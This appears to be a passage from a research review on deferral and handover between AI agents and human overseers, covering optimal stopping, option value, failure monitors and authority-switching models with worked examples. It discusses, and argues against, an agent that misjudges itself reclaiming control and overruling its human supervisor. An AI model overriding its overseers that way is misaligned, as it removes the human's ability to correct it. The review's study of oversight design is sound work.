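| Failure score | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Trained on the outcomes of all options | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.020 |

The rule trained on outcomes handed over less often than the failure rule and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than handing over every task, because the small models could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 could not. This is the best evidence so far that estimating the handover value improves a system's decisions in live use as well as in replays.

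The gain is less impressive when compared with an even simpler rule, quitting every task after one step. That rule has a utility of −0.010, only 0.030 below the best rule, and the study gives no margin of error for the difference. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers rather than better decisions about when to quit. The two learned rules differed in more than what they had learned to predict, whereas the monitors in the replay experiment differed only in that.

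The benefit also depended on the receiver. In a set of maths problems, where "intervening" meant asking the same model to work out its answer again, regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. In a set of factual questions it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, too little to distinguish from chance. Choosing well when to retry helps little if the second attempt is no better than the first. Zhang and colleagues checked this by treating the second attempt as always correct. The advantage over the failure score rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on the maths problems but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the factual questions. If the receiver is always right, though, the failure probability is in theory enough to decide when to hand over, so the remaining advantage must come from better estimation and choice of thresholds.

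No human took over in any of these experiments. The closest substitute was a planner that the researchers deliberately made worse. When 40% of its commands were random, predicting the utilities of both handing over and continuing gave a regret of 0.126, against 0.597 for predicting failure. When the planner stopped after two steps and left the task as it was, predicting both utilities gave a regret of 0.106, against 0.232 for predicting failure and 0.316 for predicting only the utility of handing over. Each test had only six runs, but the results suggest that a system that hands over to an imperfect human should estimate both utilities, as the theory requires.

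Such a monitor may not need a full set of replays. In a separate experiment with an extra option, the researchers collected only a quarter of the additional outcomes, choosing those the monitor was most uncertain about, and kept 92% of the improvement. A company might therefore need far fewer human takeovers, although the receivers in that experiment were also language models.

### Errors that the agent corrects

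A visible error doesn't mean that an agent needs help, although failure monitors commonly work by looking for errors as they happen. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that were browsing the web, editing documents or using several applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. One agent, for example, typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and went back to the airline's site.

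Recovery was more common in desktop and browser tasks from one benchmark (55%) than in a separate set of web tasks (33%). If the agent in the three-stage example could repair its own damage 55% of the time, a damaged task with one stage left would be worth 55 if the agent kept it and 48 if the engineer took over. The agent should therefore keep the task if its recovery rate is 55%, but hand it over if the rate is 33%.

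Because most recoveries are quick, waiting a couple of steps after an error can avoid an unnecessary handover. Waiting is a bad idea if one of those steps could make the damage permanent. Some errors took far longer to correct, up to 78 steps. Correcting only some of the errors was usually not enough to complete a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

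Duan and colleagues built a program to predict, from the last few steps, which errors would persist. It caught 59% to 75% of them, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test any interventions, so we can't tell from the study how often a person would have done better. Recovery rates also change quickly between model versions. On tasks where all three models in one comparison made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. A rule tuned to one model may therefore call in a person too often when it is used with the next.

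### When people step in unasked

People who watch an agent and can take over at any time also seem to tolerate single mistakes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers used a separately trained program to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to finishing.

Just before a takeover, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, although its latest action was, on average, about as good as at other times. A rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the latest action. Both rules gave many false alarms, and only 17.5% of the progress rule's predictions were correct. The study's protocol may have encouraged this pattern, because it describes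 participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress.

Web users gave similar reasons for stepping in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an agent. The users intervened when the agent made mistakes, repeated the same useless action, or did something they didn't want but had never told it to avoid. One group rarely intervened, usually did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Of the recorded habits, this is the closest to a permanent handover, but the data contain only 11 steps at which those users intervened.

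Other users stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially if they feared a mistake they couldn't undo or if they had already had to repeat the task. This pre-emptive handover makes sense for the same reason as in the version of the three-stage task where damage is final. Experience may also affect when people intervene. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it work alone for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

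Taking over doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the robot study, between 52% and 70% of human corrections, depending on the participant, were better than the action the robot would have taken. Roughly 30% of the periods under human control left the robot further from its goal than before. A monitor trained to copy the timing of these takeovers would learn when people choose to act, but it would also need data on how the takeovers turned out to predict whether a handover is worthwhile.

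## Why is the handover treated as irreversible?

In the example so far, the agent has no further part in the migration once the engineer takes over. The job doesn't require this. She could repair the four thousand records in an hour and then restart the agent. Modellers have several reasons for ruling this out, some better than others. To judge them, we first need to separate three claims that people can make by calling a handover "irreversible".

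### No return, no reclaiming, no undoing

"Irreversible" can mean three things here. In the model, the human takes every remaining step after a handover, and the equations include no way for control to return to the agent. As a rule about authority, it means that the agent may not take control back, although the human may return it. It can also describe effects in the world that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of a database that has no backup.

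Any of these can hold without the others. If the engineer restores everything from a backup and finishes the job herself, the agent never regains control, but she has undone all its work. An agent that deletes the only copy of the data has done something irreversible, even if it never hands over control.

The valuation assumes only that the human keeps control until the task ends. The handover value $H_t(s)$ therefore averages the human's rewards under her policy $\mu$ over the rest of the task, and the agent's policy doesn't appear in it. Permanent damage needs no extra assumption because the transition probabilities already describe it. For example, the probability of getting from "deleted" to "intact" is zero whatever anyone does.

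If the human can give the task back, $H_t(s)$ becomes a lower bound on the value of a handover, provided she does so only when it doesn't reduce the expected return. She can always keep the task, so the extra option can't make her expected result worse. A person who gives the task back too early, perhaps because she is tired, could do worse than $H_t(s)$.

### A simpler calculation

Treating the handover as permanent makes the problem one of optimal stopping. It also lets a company estimate the value of a handover, $H_t(s)$, from its engineers' records without knowing how the agent behaves, and the estimate for a given state remains valid when the company installs a new version of the agent. If control could return to the agent, that value would also depend on how well the agent did afterwards, so the company would have to revise its estimates with every new version.

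Making the handover permanent also leaves fewer possibilities to consider, though this saves less calculation than the counts suggest. In a ten-step task, a permanent handover can happen before any step or not at all, which makes 11 cases. If either party can take any step, there are 1,024 ways to divide the work. However, working backwards requires only two values for each state, one with the agent in control and one with the human in control, rather than a list of every case. Allowing control to switch back therefore only roughly doubles the number of values to calculate.

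The greater benefit of making the handover irreversible is that it limits how errors add up. An error of at most $e$ in the handover value causes a loss of at most $2e$, but the proof of that bound relies on each task having at most one handover. If control passes back and forth, every handover can add its own error.

These are good reasons to study the permanent case first. They don't show that a company should run its systems that way.

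### Experts that can only finish the job

Some experts can't work one step at a time, so a system has to give them all the rest of the task or none of it. Rayan and Tewari test this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A neural network builds a route through 50 cities by choosing one city after another. The expert is Gurobi, an optimisation program that works on the route as a whole. It can keep the first part of the network's route fixed and complete the rest, but it can't choose just the next city. Getting a single city from it would take about as much computation as a full route.

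For an output with $N$ positions, the loss with a single handover is

$$L_{\text{once}}=\sum_{j=1}^{N+1}\Big(\ell(y,\hat y_{<j})+\tilde c_j(x,\hat y_{<j},y)\Big)\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=j].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer and $r(x)$ is the position at which the expert takes over. The model has produced $\hat y_{<j}$, the part of the answer before position $j$, and $\ell$ is the loss on that part. The expert's cost for everything from $j$ onwards is $\tilde c_j$. In the routing test, $\ell$ is the length of the network's part of the route, and $\tilde c_j$ is the length of Gurobi's part plus a penalty for each city handed over. Deferring the whole task is the special case in which $j$ can only be 1 or $N+1$.

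$\tilde c_j$ plays the same role as the handover value, but with the opposite sign. Gurobi has to keep the cities the network has already chosen, so the network's mistakes are permanent too.

Because $r(x)$ depends only on the input, the rule is a clock rule with a separate setting for each task. It fixes the handover point before the work begins, so it can't respond to anything that happens along the way. This restriction harms performance less in routing than in the three-stage task, because a network that always picks its highest-scoring city produces the same route from the same map every time.

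In the experiments, Rayan and Tewari also gave the rule information that the formula doesn't suggest, namely the network's internal representation of the map and the network's scores for its choices. Both come from running the network. A system can easily draft a route and discard half of it, but an agent can't do the same with a migration on a live database, although it could rehearse on a copy.

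The second test used news summaries of up to 20 tokens. A small language model began each summary, and a larger one could take over. For each rule, Rayan and Tewari plotted the loss against the number of cities or tokens handed over and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much each rule reduced that area compared with handing over at random. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five runs of 100 test cases.

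| Rule | Routes | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-task deferral | 6.2% (2.1) | 0.4% (3.5) |
| One handover, where the model is least confident | −4.4% (3.6) | −1.5% (2.1) |
| One handover, at a learned point | 11.5% (2.4) | 2.4% (4.0) |
| Deferral of single tokens, learned | not possible | 7.6% (0.9) |

On routes, the learned handover beat whole-task deferral by about five percentage points, roughly twice the spread between runs. Rayan and Tewari still call the improvement marginal and attribute this to Gurobi's inability to produce smaller pieces. On summaries, the two-point advantage is smaller than the spread between runs. However, their separate results for the same summary rule give a spread of only 0.8, so it is hard to tell how noisy the comparison is.

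The model's confidence in its next choice was again a poor guide to when it should hand over. On routes, handing over at the point of least confidence did worse than handing over at a random point, and on summaries it did no better.

The number of permitted handover points also affected the results. For routes, the learned rule improved on random by 6.1% with five points, which is no better than whole-task deferral, and by 11.5% with 45. For summaries, the improvement was 2.5% with four points but only 1.2% with all 21. Extra points can't harm a perfect rule, which could ignore them, but a learned rule has to distinguish between neighbouring points that give almost the same result. The main comparison uses the best setting for each task, so it slightly overstates the benefit of learned handover.

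Both experts were programs, and this reason for making the handover permanent applies poorly to people. An engineer can repair a batch of records and stop. She is like Gurobi only if doing one step takes nearly as much effort as doing all the rest, which can happen when most of the work is understanding what went wrong.

### Switching, responsibility and authority

Each switch takes time and loses context. If the engineer returns the migration, the agent has to find out what she changed, just as she had to find out what it had done. Whether this justifies a permanent handover depends on how much work remains. In the three-stage example, suppose she has repaired the damage and one stage is left. The task is worth 88 if she finishes it and 90 if the agent does, so it is better for her to continue if switching back would reduce the task's value by more than 2.

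With seven stages left after the repair, the task is worth 16 if she keeps it and about 61 if the agent takes it back and can call her once more. Switching back would have to carry a penalty of more than 45 to justify leaving her in control. Even when the penalty is large, a model can subtract it for each switch instead of forbidding switches. The human then keeps control wherever the gain from returning it doesn't exceed the penalty.

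Permanence also seems to make responsibility clear, since the engineer answers for everything after the handover. But knowing who was in control at a given time doesn't establish who caused the result. If the migration fails in stage 3 because the agent cut off some addresses in stage 1, the agent caused the failure even though the engineer was in control when it happened. A log of who controlled each step would provide the same information as a permanent handover, however often control changed hands. The concern about responsibility is therefore a reason for explicit transfers and good records, which don't require permanence.

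A stronger reason to stop the agent from reclaiming control is that it can misjudge how well it would do. An agent that hasn't noticed the shortened addresses will think the database is sound and expect to do well. If it could take the task back whenever it expected to do better than the engineer, it would be most likely to overrule her in some of the cases where she is most needed.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed the interfaces of 22 systems in which agents carry out tasks for users. They distinguish interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user takes control of the environment or of steps in the agent's work. They favour regulating these controls partly because users can then reassert their authority without relying on the agent to decide when to involve them. They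 didn't test how well people use the controls.

This argument counts against returning control on a fixed timer, as in the $h$-step takeovers in Menkes and colleagues' model, but not against letting the human choose to return it. To preserve the human's authority, a real system with such a timer would have to let her extend the takeover.

Feng and colleagues also ask what should happen to actions the agent has already started. The system might abort them at once, let the current step finish or help the user roll it back. The formula for a handover rule divides the return cleanly between the agent's part and the human's part, but a delete command may still be running when the engineer takes over. The model can allow for this by including the running command in the state she inherits, though she would still need a way to stop it.

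### The value of waiting

The theory of when to make an irreversible choice comes largely from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop natural areas whose future value is uncertain. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If planners may later learn how much people value the area, they should be slower to develop it than today's expected benefits alone would justify, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call this extra value of preservation quasi-option value. Henry (1974) made a similar argument and called the result the irreversibility effect.

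*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Suppose the canal costs 100, including the loss of the park, and its benefits will be either 160 or 60, with equal probability. The average benefit is 110, so building now is worth 10. If the planners will learn the actual benefits in a year, they can wait and build only if the benefits are 160. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, leaving aside the lost year of use. If they could recover the full 100 after bad news, building now would also be worth 30, and there would be no reason to wait.

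In their main model, the benefits $V$ change by random percentages over time and the cost $F$ is fixed. The best rule is to invest when the benefits reach

$$V^*=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}\,F,\qquad\text{where } \tfrac12\sigma^2\varepsilon(\varepsilon-1)+\alpha\varepsilon=\rho \ \text{ and }\ \varepsilon>1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected growth rate of the benefits, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their yearly percentage change and $\rho$ is the discount rate. If the benefits have no expected growth and both $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ are 0.02, then $\varepsilon=2$, and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project whose benefits equal its cost is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, because the benefits may rise and the investor can decline to invest if they fall.

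In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) notes that most investments are largely irreversible and that the firm can delay them. Similarly, an agent can't take a task back after a permanent handover, but it can usually delay the handover. An agent that ignores the option to wait makes the same mistake as a firm that invests whenever benefits exceed costs.

### When carrying on is irreversible too

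The case for delaying the canal is that planners can still build it next year, whereas nobody can restore the Everglades once it is built. An agent that delays a handover, however, does another stage of the work in the meantime and may damage the database. It can still hand over afterwards, but by then the human may be unable to save the task. Handing over and carrying on can therefore both be irreversible, so advice to keep one's options open doesn't settle which to choose.

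McDonald and Siegel come closest to this situation when they let a project's benefits suddenly drop to zero, as when a competitor's invention makes a product useless. If the yearly chance of this is $\lambda$, it affects the rule in the same way as adding $\lambda$ to the discount rate. In the example above, a 10% chance raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 4, so the investor should invest when the benefits are 1.33 times the cost instead of waiting until they are twice the cost. The risk that the human will soon be unable to help is also a reason to call her earlier. But the agent's own work causes that loss, whereas the investor's waiting doesn't cause the competitor's invention.

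The gain from waiting before a handover can be divided into the value of new information and a value of postponement that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* divides the option value used by Dixit and Pindyck in investment theory this way. Traeger (2014) explains that this option value is the whole net value of preserving an asset with learning, whereas quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves the asset.

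Postponing a handover saves the human work, but its net value is negative if the harm from the agent's errors outweighs the time saved. The next table compares an immediate handover with letting the agent do at least the first stage, in four versions of the three-stage task. An agent that can't see damage has to follow the best clock rule, while one that can see it follows the best rule overall.

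| Agent's error rate per stage | Damage | Hand over now | Carry on, damage unseen | Carry on, damage seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Repairable | 64 | 75.60 | 81.30 |
| 10% | Final | 64 | 72.90 | 72.90 |
| 20% | Repairable | 64 | 68.96 | 72.16 |
| 20% | Final | 64 | 60.80 | 60.80 |

In the original task, waiting is worth 17.30 more than handing over now. Of this, 11.60 comes from the agent's cheaper work and 5.70 from being able to see damage and respond to it. If damage is final, seeing it is worth nothing because it is too late for anyone to respond. This differs slightly from the case in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, where delay brings no gain if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

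The theory applies more fully when the agent can learn something without changing the database. Suppose the agent in the last version can run a read-only check before stage 1 that shows whether its planned work would fail. It can then hand over immediately in the 20% of tasks where the work would fail, and complete the stage before handing over in the rest. The expected value is 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 76 = 73.6, so the agent should run the check if doing so reduces this value by less than 9.6.

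Keeping an untouched copy of the old database also changes the decision. Suppose the engineer has time to restart from the copy after an error in either of the first two stages, and that restarting is worth 64, the same as an immediate handover. If the agent carries on, a sound task before stage 2 is then worth 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 64 = 83.2, and the value at the start is 0.8 × 83.2 + 0.2 × 64 = 79.36. The agent should now begin the task itself, even though its error rate is the same as before.

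## What is gained if control can come back?

After a permanent handover, the engineer has to stay with the migration even after she has fixed the problem the agent called her about. If she could give control back, each handover would take less of her time, and the agent could call her for problems that don't justify a whole night's work. The gain depends on how much time and effort each switch takes and on how well the agent would do after it resumed the task.

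### A value for each party in control

Under returnable control, two migrations in the same condition can have different values, because switching has a cost and so it matters who is in control now. Let $\kappa$ be the handover fee, the one-time loss from passing control to the human, and let $b$ be the hand-back fee, the loss from passing it back to the agent. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, the human follows $\mu$ and her time costs $c$ per step, the values of letting each of them take the next step are

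$$C_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V^{\text{agent}}_{t+1}(s')\mid a\sim\pi\big],\qquad D_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-c+V^{\text{human}}_{t+1}(s')\mid a\sim\mu\big].$$

Whoever is in control either takes the step or passes control across and pays the fee:

$$V^{\text{agent}}_t(s)=\max\{C_t(s),\,D_t(s)-\kappa\},\qquad V^{\text{human}}_t(s)=\max\{D_t(s),\,C_t(s)-b\}.$$

At the end of the task, both values equal the final payment $g(s)$. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation finds both values for every state at one step before moving to the previous step. If $C_t$ and $D_t$ differ by less than the fees, the party in control keeps it, so small differences don't cause repeated switching.

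Permanent handover is the case where $b$ is so large that handing control back is never worthwhile. The second equation then becomes $V^{\text{human}}_t(s)=D_t(s)$, which is the recursion for the handover value $H_t(s)$. With $\kappa=0$, the first equation becomes the stopping equation for permanent handover.

Lowering the hand-back fee $b$ can't reduce the value of the best rule. For any fixed rule, the fee lowers the value by $b$ times the average number of hand-backs, so every rule does at least as well when $b$ is smaller. Permanent rules are still available, and the fee doesn't affect their value because they never hand control back. Free hand-back is therefore never worse than permanence, provided that the human can keep control and the estimates behind the rule are right.

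### The price of permanence

The gain from returnable control is the best value when control can return to the agent minus the best value when handover is permanent. In the three-stage example, the task is worth 81.42 at the start if control can return without penalty and 81.30 if handover is permanent, a gain of only 0.12. Handing back helps only after the engineer has repaired damage from stage 1, when the last stage is worth 2 more if the agent does it. Damage appears in stage 1 in 10% of tasks and she repairs 60% of it, so handing back adds 2 in 6% of tasks. If handing back carries a penalty of more than 2, the gain disappears.

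The result is different for longer versions of the same task, because after an early repair many stages remain that the agent could do more cheaply than the human.

| Stages in the task | Permanent handover | Free hand-back | Price of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.30 | 81.42 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 71.52 | 73.19 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 55.25 | 61.97 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 44.75 | 55.17 | 10.4 |

In the ten-stage version, if damage occurs in either of the first two stages, the task isn't worth a permanent handover and the agent should abandon it. With free hand-back, the same damaged tasks are worth 25 and 27.

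Permanence can also lose a lot of value in a short task if the agent is bad at only one part of it. Suppose a task has three stages, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.98 in stages 1 and 3 but 0.7 in stage 2. Any failure is final. The human never fails and costs 12 per stage. Under permanence, the agent does stage 1 and the human does the rest, so the task is worth 0.98 × 76 = 74.48. With free hand-back, the human does only stage 2, and the task is worth 0.98 × (98 − 12) = 84.28, which is 9.80 more. If handing back has a fee, it is still worthwhile as long as the fee is below 10, because the last stage is worth 98 when the agent does it and 88 when the human does.

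All of that gain comes from saving the human's time. With hand-back, the task ends well 96% of the time instead of 98%, because the agent does the last stage. An organisation that cared only about the task ending well would leave the human in control.

If the agent's success rate is 0.7 in the third stage as well, the human should keep the task after stage 2, since she would get 88 from the last stage and the agent only 70. The task is then worth 74.48 with or without hand-back, so a permanent handover loses nothing. The agent is equally weak in stage 2 in both versions of the example, but hand-back adds value only in the first, because there the agent's difficulty ends with stage 2 instead of lasting to the end of the task.

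Permanence can also discourage handovers that would have helped. If each stage the human does lowers the value by 20 in the local version, a permanent handover before stage 2 is worth only 60, less than the 68.6 the agent would get alone. The agent therefore does stage 2, the dangerous one, itself, and the whole task is worth 67.23. If the human can hand control back without penalty, the agent does better by calling her for that stage alone, which raises the task's value to 76.44.

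The organisation may not know whether the difficulty is local or lasting. At a human cost of 12, handing back the last stage is worth 98 if the difficulty was local and 70 if it lasts, while keeping it is worth 88. The human should therefore hand back only if she is at least 64% sure that the difficulty is over. Always handing back would reduce the value in the lasting case to 56.84, which is 17.64 below the value under permanent handover. That loss is larger than any that permanence causes in this example.

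The same figures show the danger of a takeover that ends on a timer. In the model of Menkes and colleagues, a takeover lasts $h$ steps. With $h=1$, the human does exactly the right amount of work in the local version, but in the lasting version control returns to the agent at a stage it is bad at. Nothing is lost if the human can immediately take over again without a penalty; otherwise, the value falls to the same 56.84. If every takeover carries a penalty, as in their model, two short takeovers also incur twice the penalty of one long one. A fixed length suits problems that take a predictable amount of time, such as typing in a code, but not a repair that may take ten minutes or the whole night.

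### Deferring one step at a time

Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), which Joshi and colleagues designed for hospitals, is an early method in which control can come back. It takes a fixed treatment policy learned elsewhere and a set of records from the new hospital, where clinicians chose the treatments. It produces a rule for whether the software or the clinician should choose the next treatment in each state and at each time step.

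The method first estimates how patients' conditions change after each treatment. It fits a separate model for each time step, because an illness's response to treatment can change over time. It works out how plausible different models are given the records and draws a sample of them (200 in the main experiments), rather than keeping only the best-fitting one.

It then works backwards from the last step, starting from a rule that never defers. For each state and each sampled model, it compares the value of letting the clinician act now, at a fixed penalty $c$, with that of letting the software act first. The current version of the rule decides who acts afterwards. In the notation above, the deferral score of a state is the share of the $K$ sampled models in which the clinician's step comes out ahead:

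$$\tilde g_t(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\,C^{(k)}_t(s)<D^{(k)}_t(s)\,\big].$$

The method defers if this share is above a threshold $\tau$. It refines the rule by repeating the whole procedure on resampled records. Apart from the vote among models, these are the linked equations with both switching fees set to zero. With no fees, it doesn't matter who acted last, so each state needs only one value.

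Counting models this way ignores how much deferring gains or loses in each. If deferring prevents a loss of 100 in 30% of the models and loses 1 in the other 70%, its average gain is 29.3, but a majority rule would not defer. A low threshold corrects for this. In all four test tasks, the best $\tau$ was below one half (0.2 or 0.4).

One of those tasks is artificial and shows what looking ahead contributes. Each episode has 15 steps and eight states, one of which gives a reward of −5 while the others give 1. In three of the good states, the software tends to choose the action that leads towards the bad one. The better action changes about a third of the way through the episode and changes back after step 12. A useful rule has to defer while the rewards are still good, and SLTD learned to do this. When deferral carried no penalty, a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred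 only in the bad state, after the harm had happened.

The other tasks were a simulator of type 1 diabetes and two case studies built from the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The table gives the average total reward, without any deduction for the clinician's time.

| | Artificial task | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
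| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| One-shot method of Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 | −15.16 | 3.82 | 4.73 |
| One-shot method of Madras and colleagues | 5.73 | 35.39 | 3.33 | 4.97 |
| Permanent-deferral baseline | 3.04 | 13.27 | not tested | not tested |
| SLTD | 8.03 | 36.93 | 14.79 | 8.75 |

SLTD had the highest average score in every task and deferred in 34% to 51% of steps. It also beat the expert working alone, which is possible because the software did better than the expert in some states. Some of these leads are uncertain. In the artificial task, SLTD led Mozannar and Sontag's method by 1.7, but that method's score has a margin of error of 2.2. In the first HIV study, the margins of error for SLTD and the expert overlap. The HIV scores also come from a model of the illness fitted to the records, so no patient was treated under any of these rules.

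SLTD scored 8.03 in the artificial task and the permanent-deferral baseline only 3.04, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of permanence because the baseline also had no information about the expert's policy. It added a "defer" action that leads to an absorbing state, and had to choose that action without information about what the expert would go on to earn. In the diabetes task, it never deferred and scored almost the same as the software alone.

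The expert's score when acting alone gives a better comparison. Letting the expert act from the first step is a permanent handover, so a permanent rule that knew the expert's policy could have scored at least 5.49 in the artificial task. SLTD's lead over the best permanent rule in that task is therefore at most 2.54, about half the reported gap. In the diabetes task the lead is at most 2.69, compared with a reported gap of 23.66. A fair comparison would also count the expert's time, which would favour SLTD because an expert who takes over at the start works every step.

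The difficulty in the diabetes task is also closer to lasting than to local. During each simulated day, the patient's body gradually changes into that of a different patient, for whom the software's policy was never meant, and SLTD becomes more likely to defer as the day goes on. In such a task, we expect a permanent handover to lose fairly little compared with a reversible one.

SLTD's advantage depended heavily on a good model of how the illness changes. A version that assumed the dynamics stayed the same over time deferred to the expert at every step in both the artificial task and the diabetes simulator, even though it could take control back. Its scores of 5.59 and 34.33 were therefore nearly the same as the expert's alone.

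When SLTD defers, it can also give the clinician a reason by separating uncertainty about the outcome that comes from having too few records, which more data would reduce, from uncertainty that comes from the illness itself. In one sample case from the artificial task and one from the diabetes simulator, lack of data accounted for only about 1% of the variance. A clinician who sees this knows that the patient's course is hard to predict and that waiting for a better model wouldn't help much.

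### Putting a fee on each switch

SLTD penalizes each step the human takes but not the switch itself. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) penalizes both. Its objective adds up three penalties: one for what happens in the environment, one for whoever has control at each step, and one for each change of control. If two ways of sharing a task need the same human work and do equally well, the switching penalty favours the one with fewer switches.

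Each step has two layers. In the first, a switching rule picks who drives, based on the state and who was last in control. In the second, that driver chooses an action and the environment responds. This separation lets the program learn each driver's habits independently of how the road behaves, so what it learns about the road from one driver is useful for the next. At the start it has learned neither, so before each trip it plans using the most favourable assumptions consistent with its records. This leads it to try ways of dividing control that it has little data on.

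The test used a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had learned to drive on an empty road, and the simulated human judged the penalties for neighbouring squares with some random error. The program learned to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and to switch to the human as traffic grew. With no fees, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. When ten simulated drivers shared what they had learned about the road, their total losses during learning were much smaller than with a standard algorithm that couldn't share. With only one driver, the two algorithms did about equally well.

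The study doesn't include a permanent handover, and its road favors one more than other settings might. A trip has only ten rows, and heavy traffic continues from one row to the next with probability 0.99, so a trip that starts in heavy traffic stays in it to the end about 90% of the time. Learning also took 20,000 trips for the single driver, far more than a company could ask of an engineer.

The more recent models include more detail about whether a switch actually happens. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses linked equations like those above, written in terms of costs, but gives the human more authority than the machine. If she is in control, the machine gets it only when both agree. If the machine is in control, she can ask it to agree to a transfer or try to override it, which works only with probability $p$.

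Let $\Delta$ be how much putting her in control would improve the rest of the task, $h$ her fee for taking over and $a$ the machine's fee for agreeing to a transfer. Leaving the machine in control gains nothing, an override gains $p\Delta-h$ on average and an agreed transfer gains $\Delta-h-a$. With $h=3$, $a=2$ and $p=0.75$, she should leave the machine in control if $\Delta$ is below 4, override it if $\Delta$ is between 4 and 8, and arrange an agreed transfer if $\Delta$ is above 8. She should give control back only if the machine would improve the rest of the task by at least 5, the sum of the two fees. She would therefore hand back in the example with a local difficulty, where the gain is 10, but not in the original three-stage task, where it is 2.

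Overrides less reliable than $h/(h+a)$, which is 0.6 here, are never the best choice. With $p=0.5$, she should arrange a transfer if the improvement is above 5 and otherwise do nothing. Under the conditions in Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem, she would instead transfer as soon as the improvement passes 4, although the two fees add up to 5. In their proof, they compare doing nothing with an override but not with an agreed transfer, so a designer should compare all three options.

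The probability $p$ has different meanings in two companion papers that use the same equations. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), it is the chance that the human chooses to step in at all. The system needs a better stop button if overrides fail, but better alerts if people don't notice that they should step in.

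The companion paper tests the rule on a simulated drone that has to descend to a set height within three seconds. A simulated human brings it down quickly, while an automatic controller takes longer but uses less control effort.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controller throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
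| Human whenever the error is above a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Best switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The best rule keeps the human in control until about two thirds of the way through the descent, then returns control to the automatic controller. Its total cost is 6% lower than with the human alone and 11% lower than with the automatic controller alone. (The savings of 35% and 47% given in the paper's conclusion don't match its results.) Leaving aside the fee for the first transfer, human control throughout is the same as a permanent handover at the start, so making the handover permanent adds at most about 6% to the total cost here. The threshold rule can also take control and give it back, but it did worse than either party alone because it reacted to the error without considering the fees or the human's readiness to step in.

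### When errors come in clusters

An agent's mistake can make its next mistake more likely, for example if a false claim about the database stays in its notes. This added risk remains after the repair but fades with time, so it is hard to know when to hand back control. In the three-stage example, if the agent's success rate in the stage after a repair fell from 90% to 70%, the engineer should finish the job herself even if handing back control took no extra work.

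*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* builds this pattern into a model of delegation. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, and the increase fades over time. While the human is in control, she can spend effort on checking, which weakens this effect. The system is also penalized for every switch. It sets how urgently it seeks a switch, which then happens after a random delay.

Records of real agents give some support for the idea. In 78 coding sessions held out from fitting, which contained 52 incidents, and in a second set of 950 task runs, a model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than one that used only the context. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional. Incidents could also cluster because some tasks are hard in ways the context doesn't capture. In that case, an earlier error would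 predict later ones without causing them, and correcting it wouldn't make the agent safer.

The tests of control itself used a synthetic project. The next table gives the average score, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Rule | Agent in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No switching | −98.13 | −96.03 |
| Learned switching, without memory of when incidents happened | −94.95 | −97.22 |
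| Learned switching, with that memory | −93.61 | −94.68 |

Both learned rules did better than leaving the agent alone when the agent started. When the human started, the learned rule without the memory did worse than never giving control back, and of the eight learning methods in the study, only the one in the last row had a higher average than permanent human control. The theorem that free hand-back is never worse applies to the best rule, and most of the learned rules fell short of that rule by more than the benefit of being able to return control.

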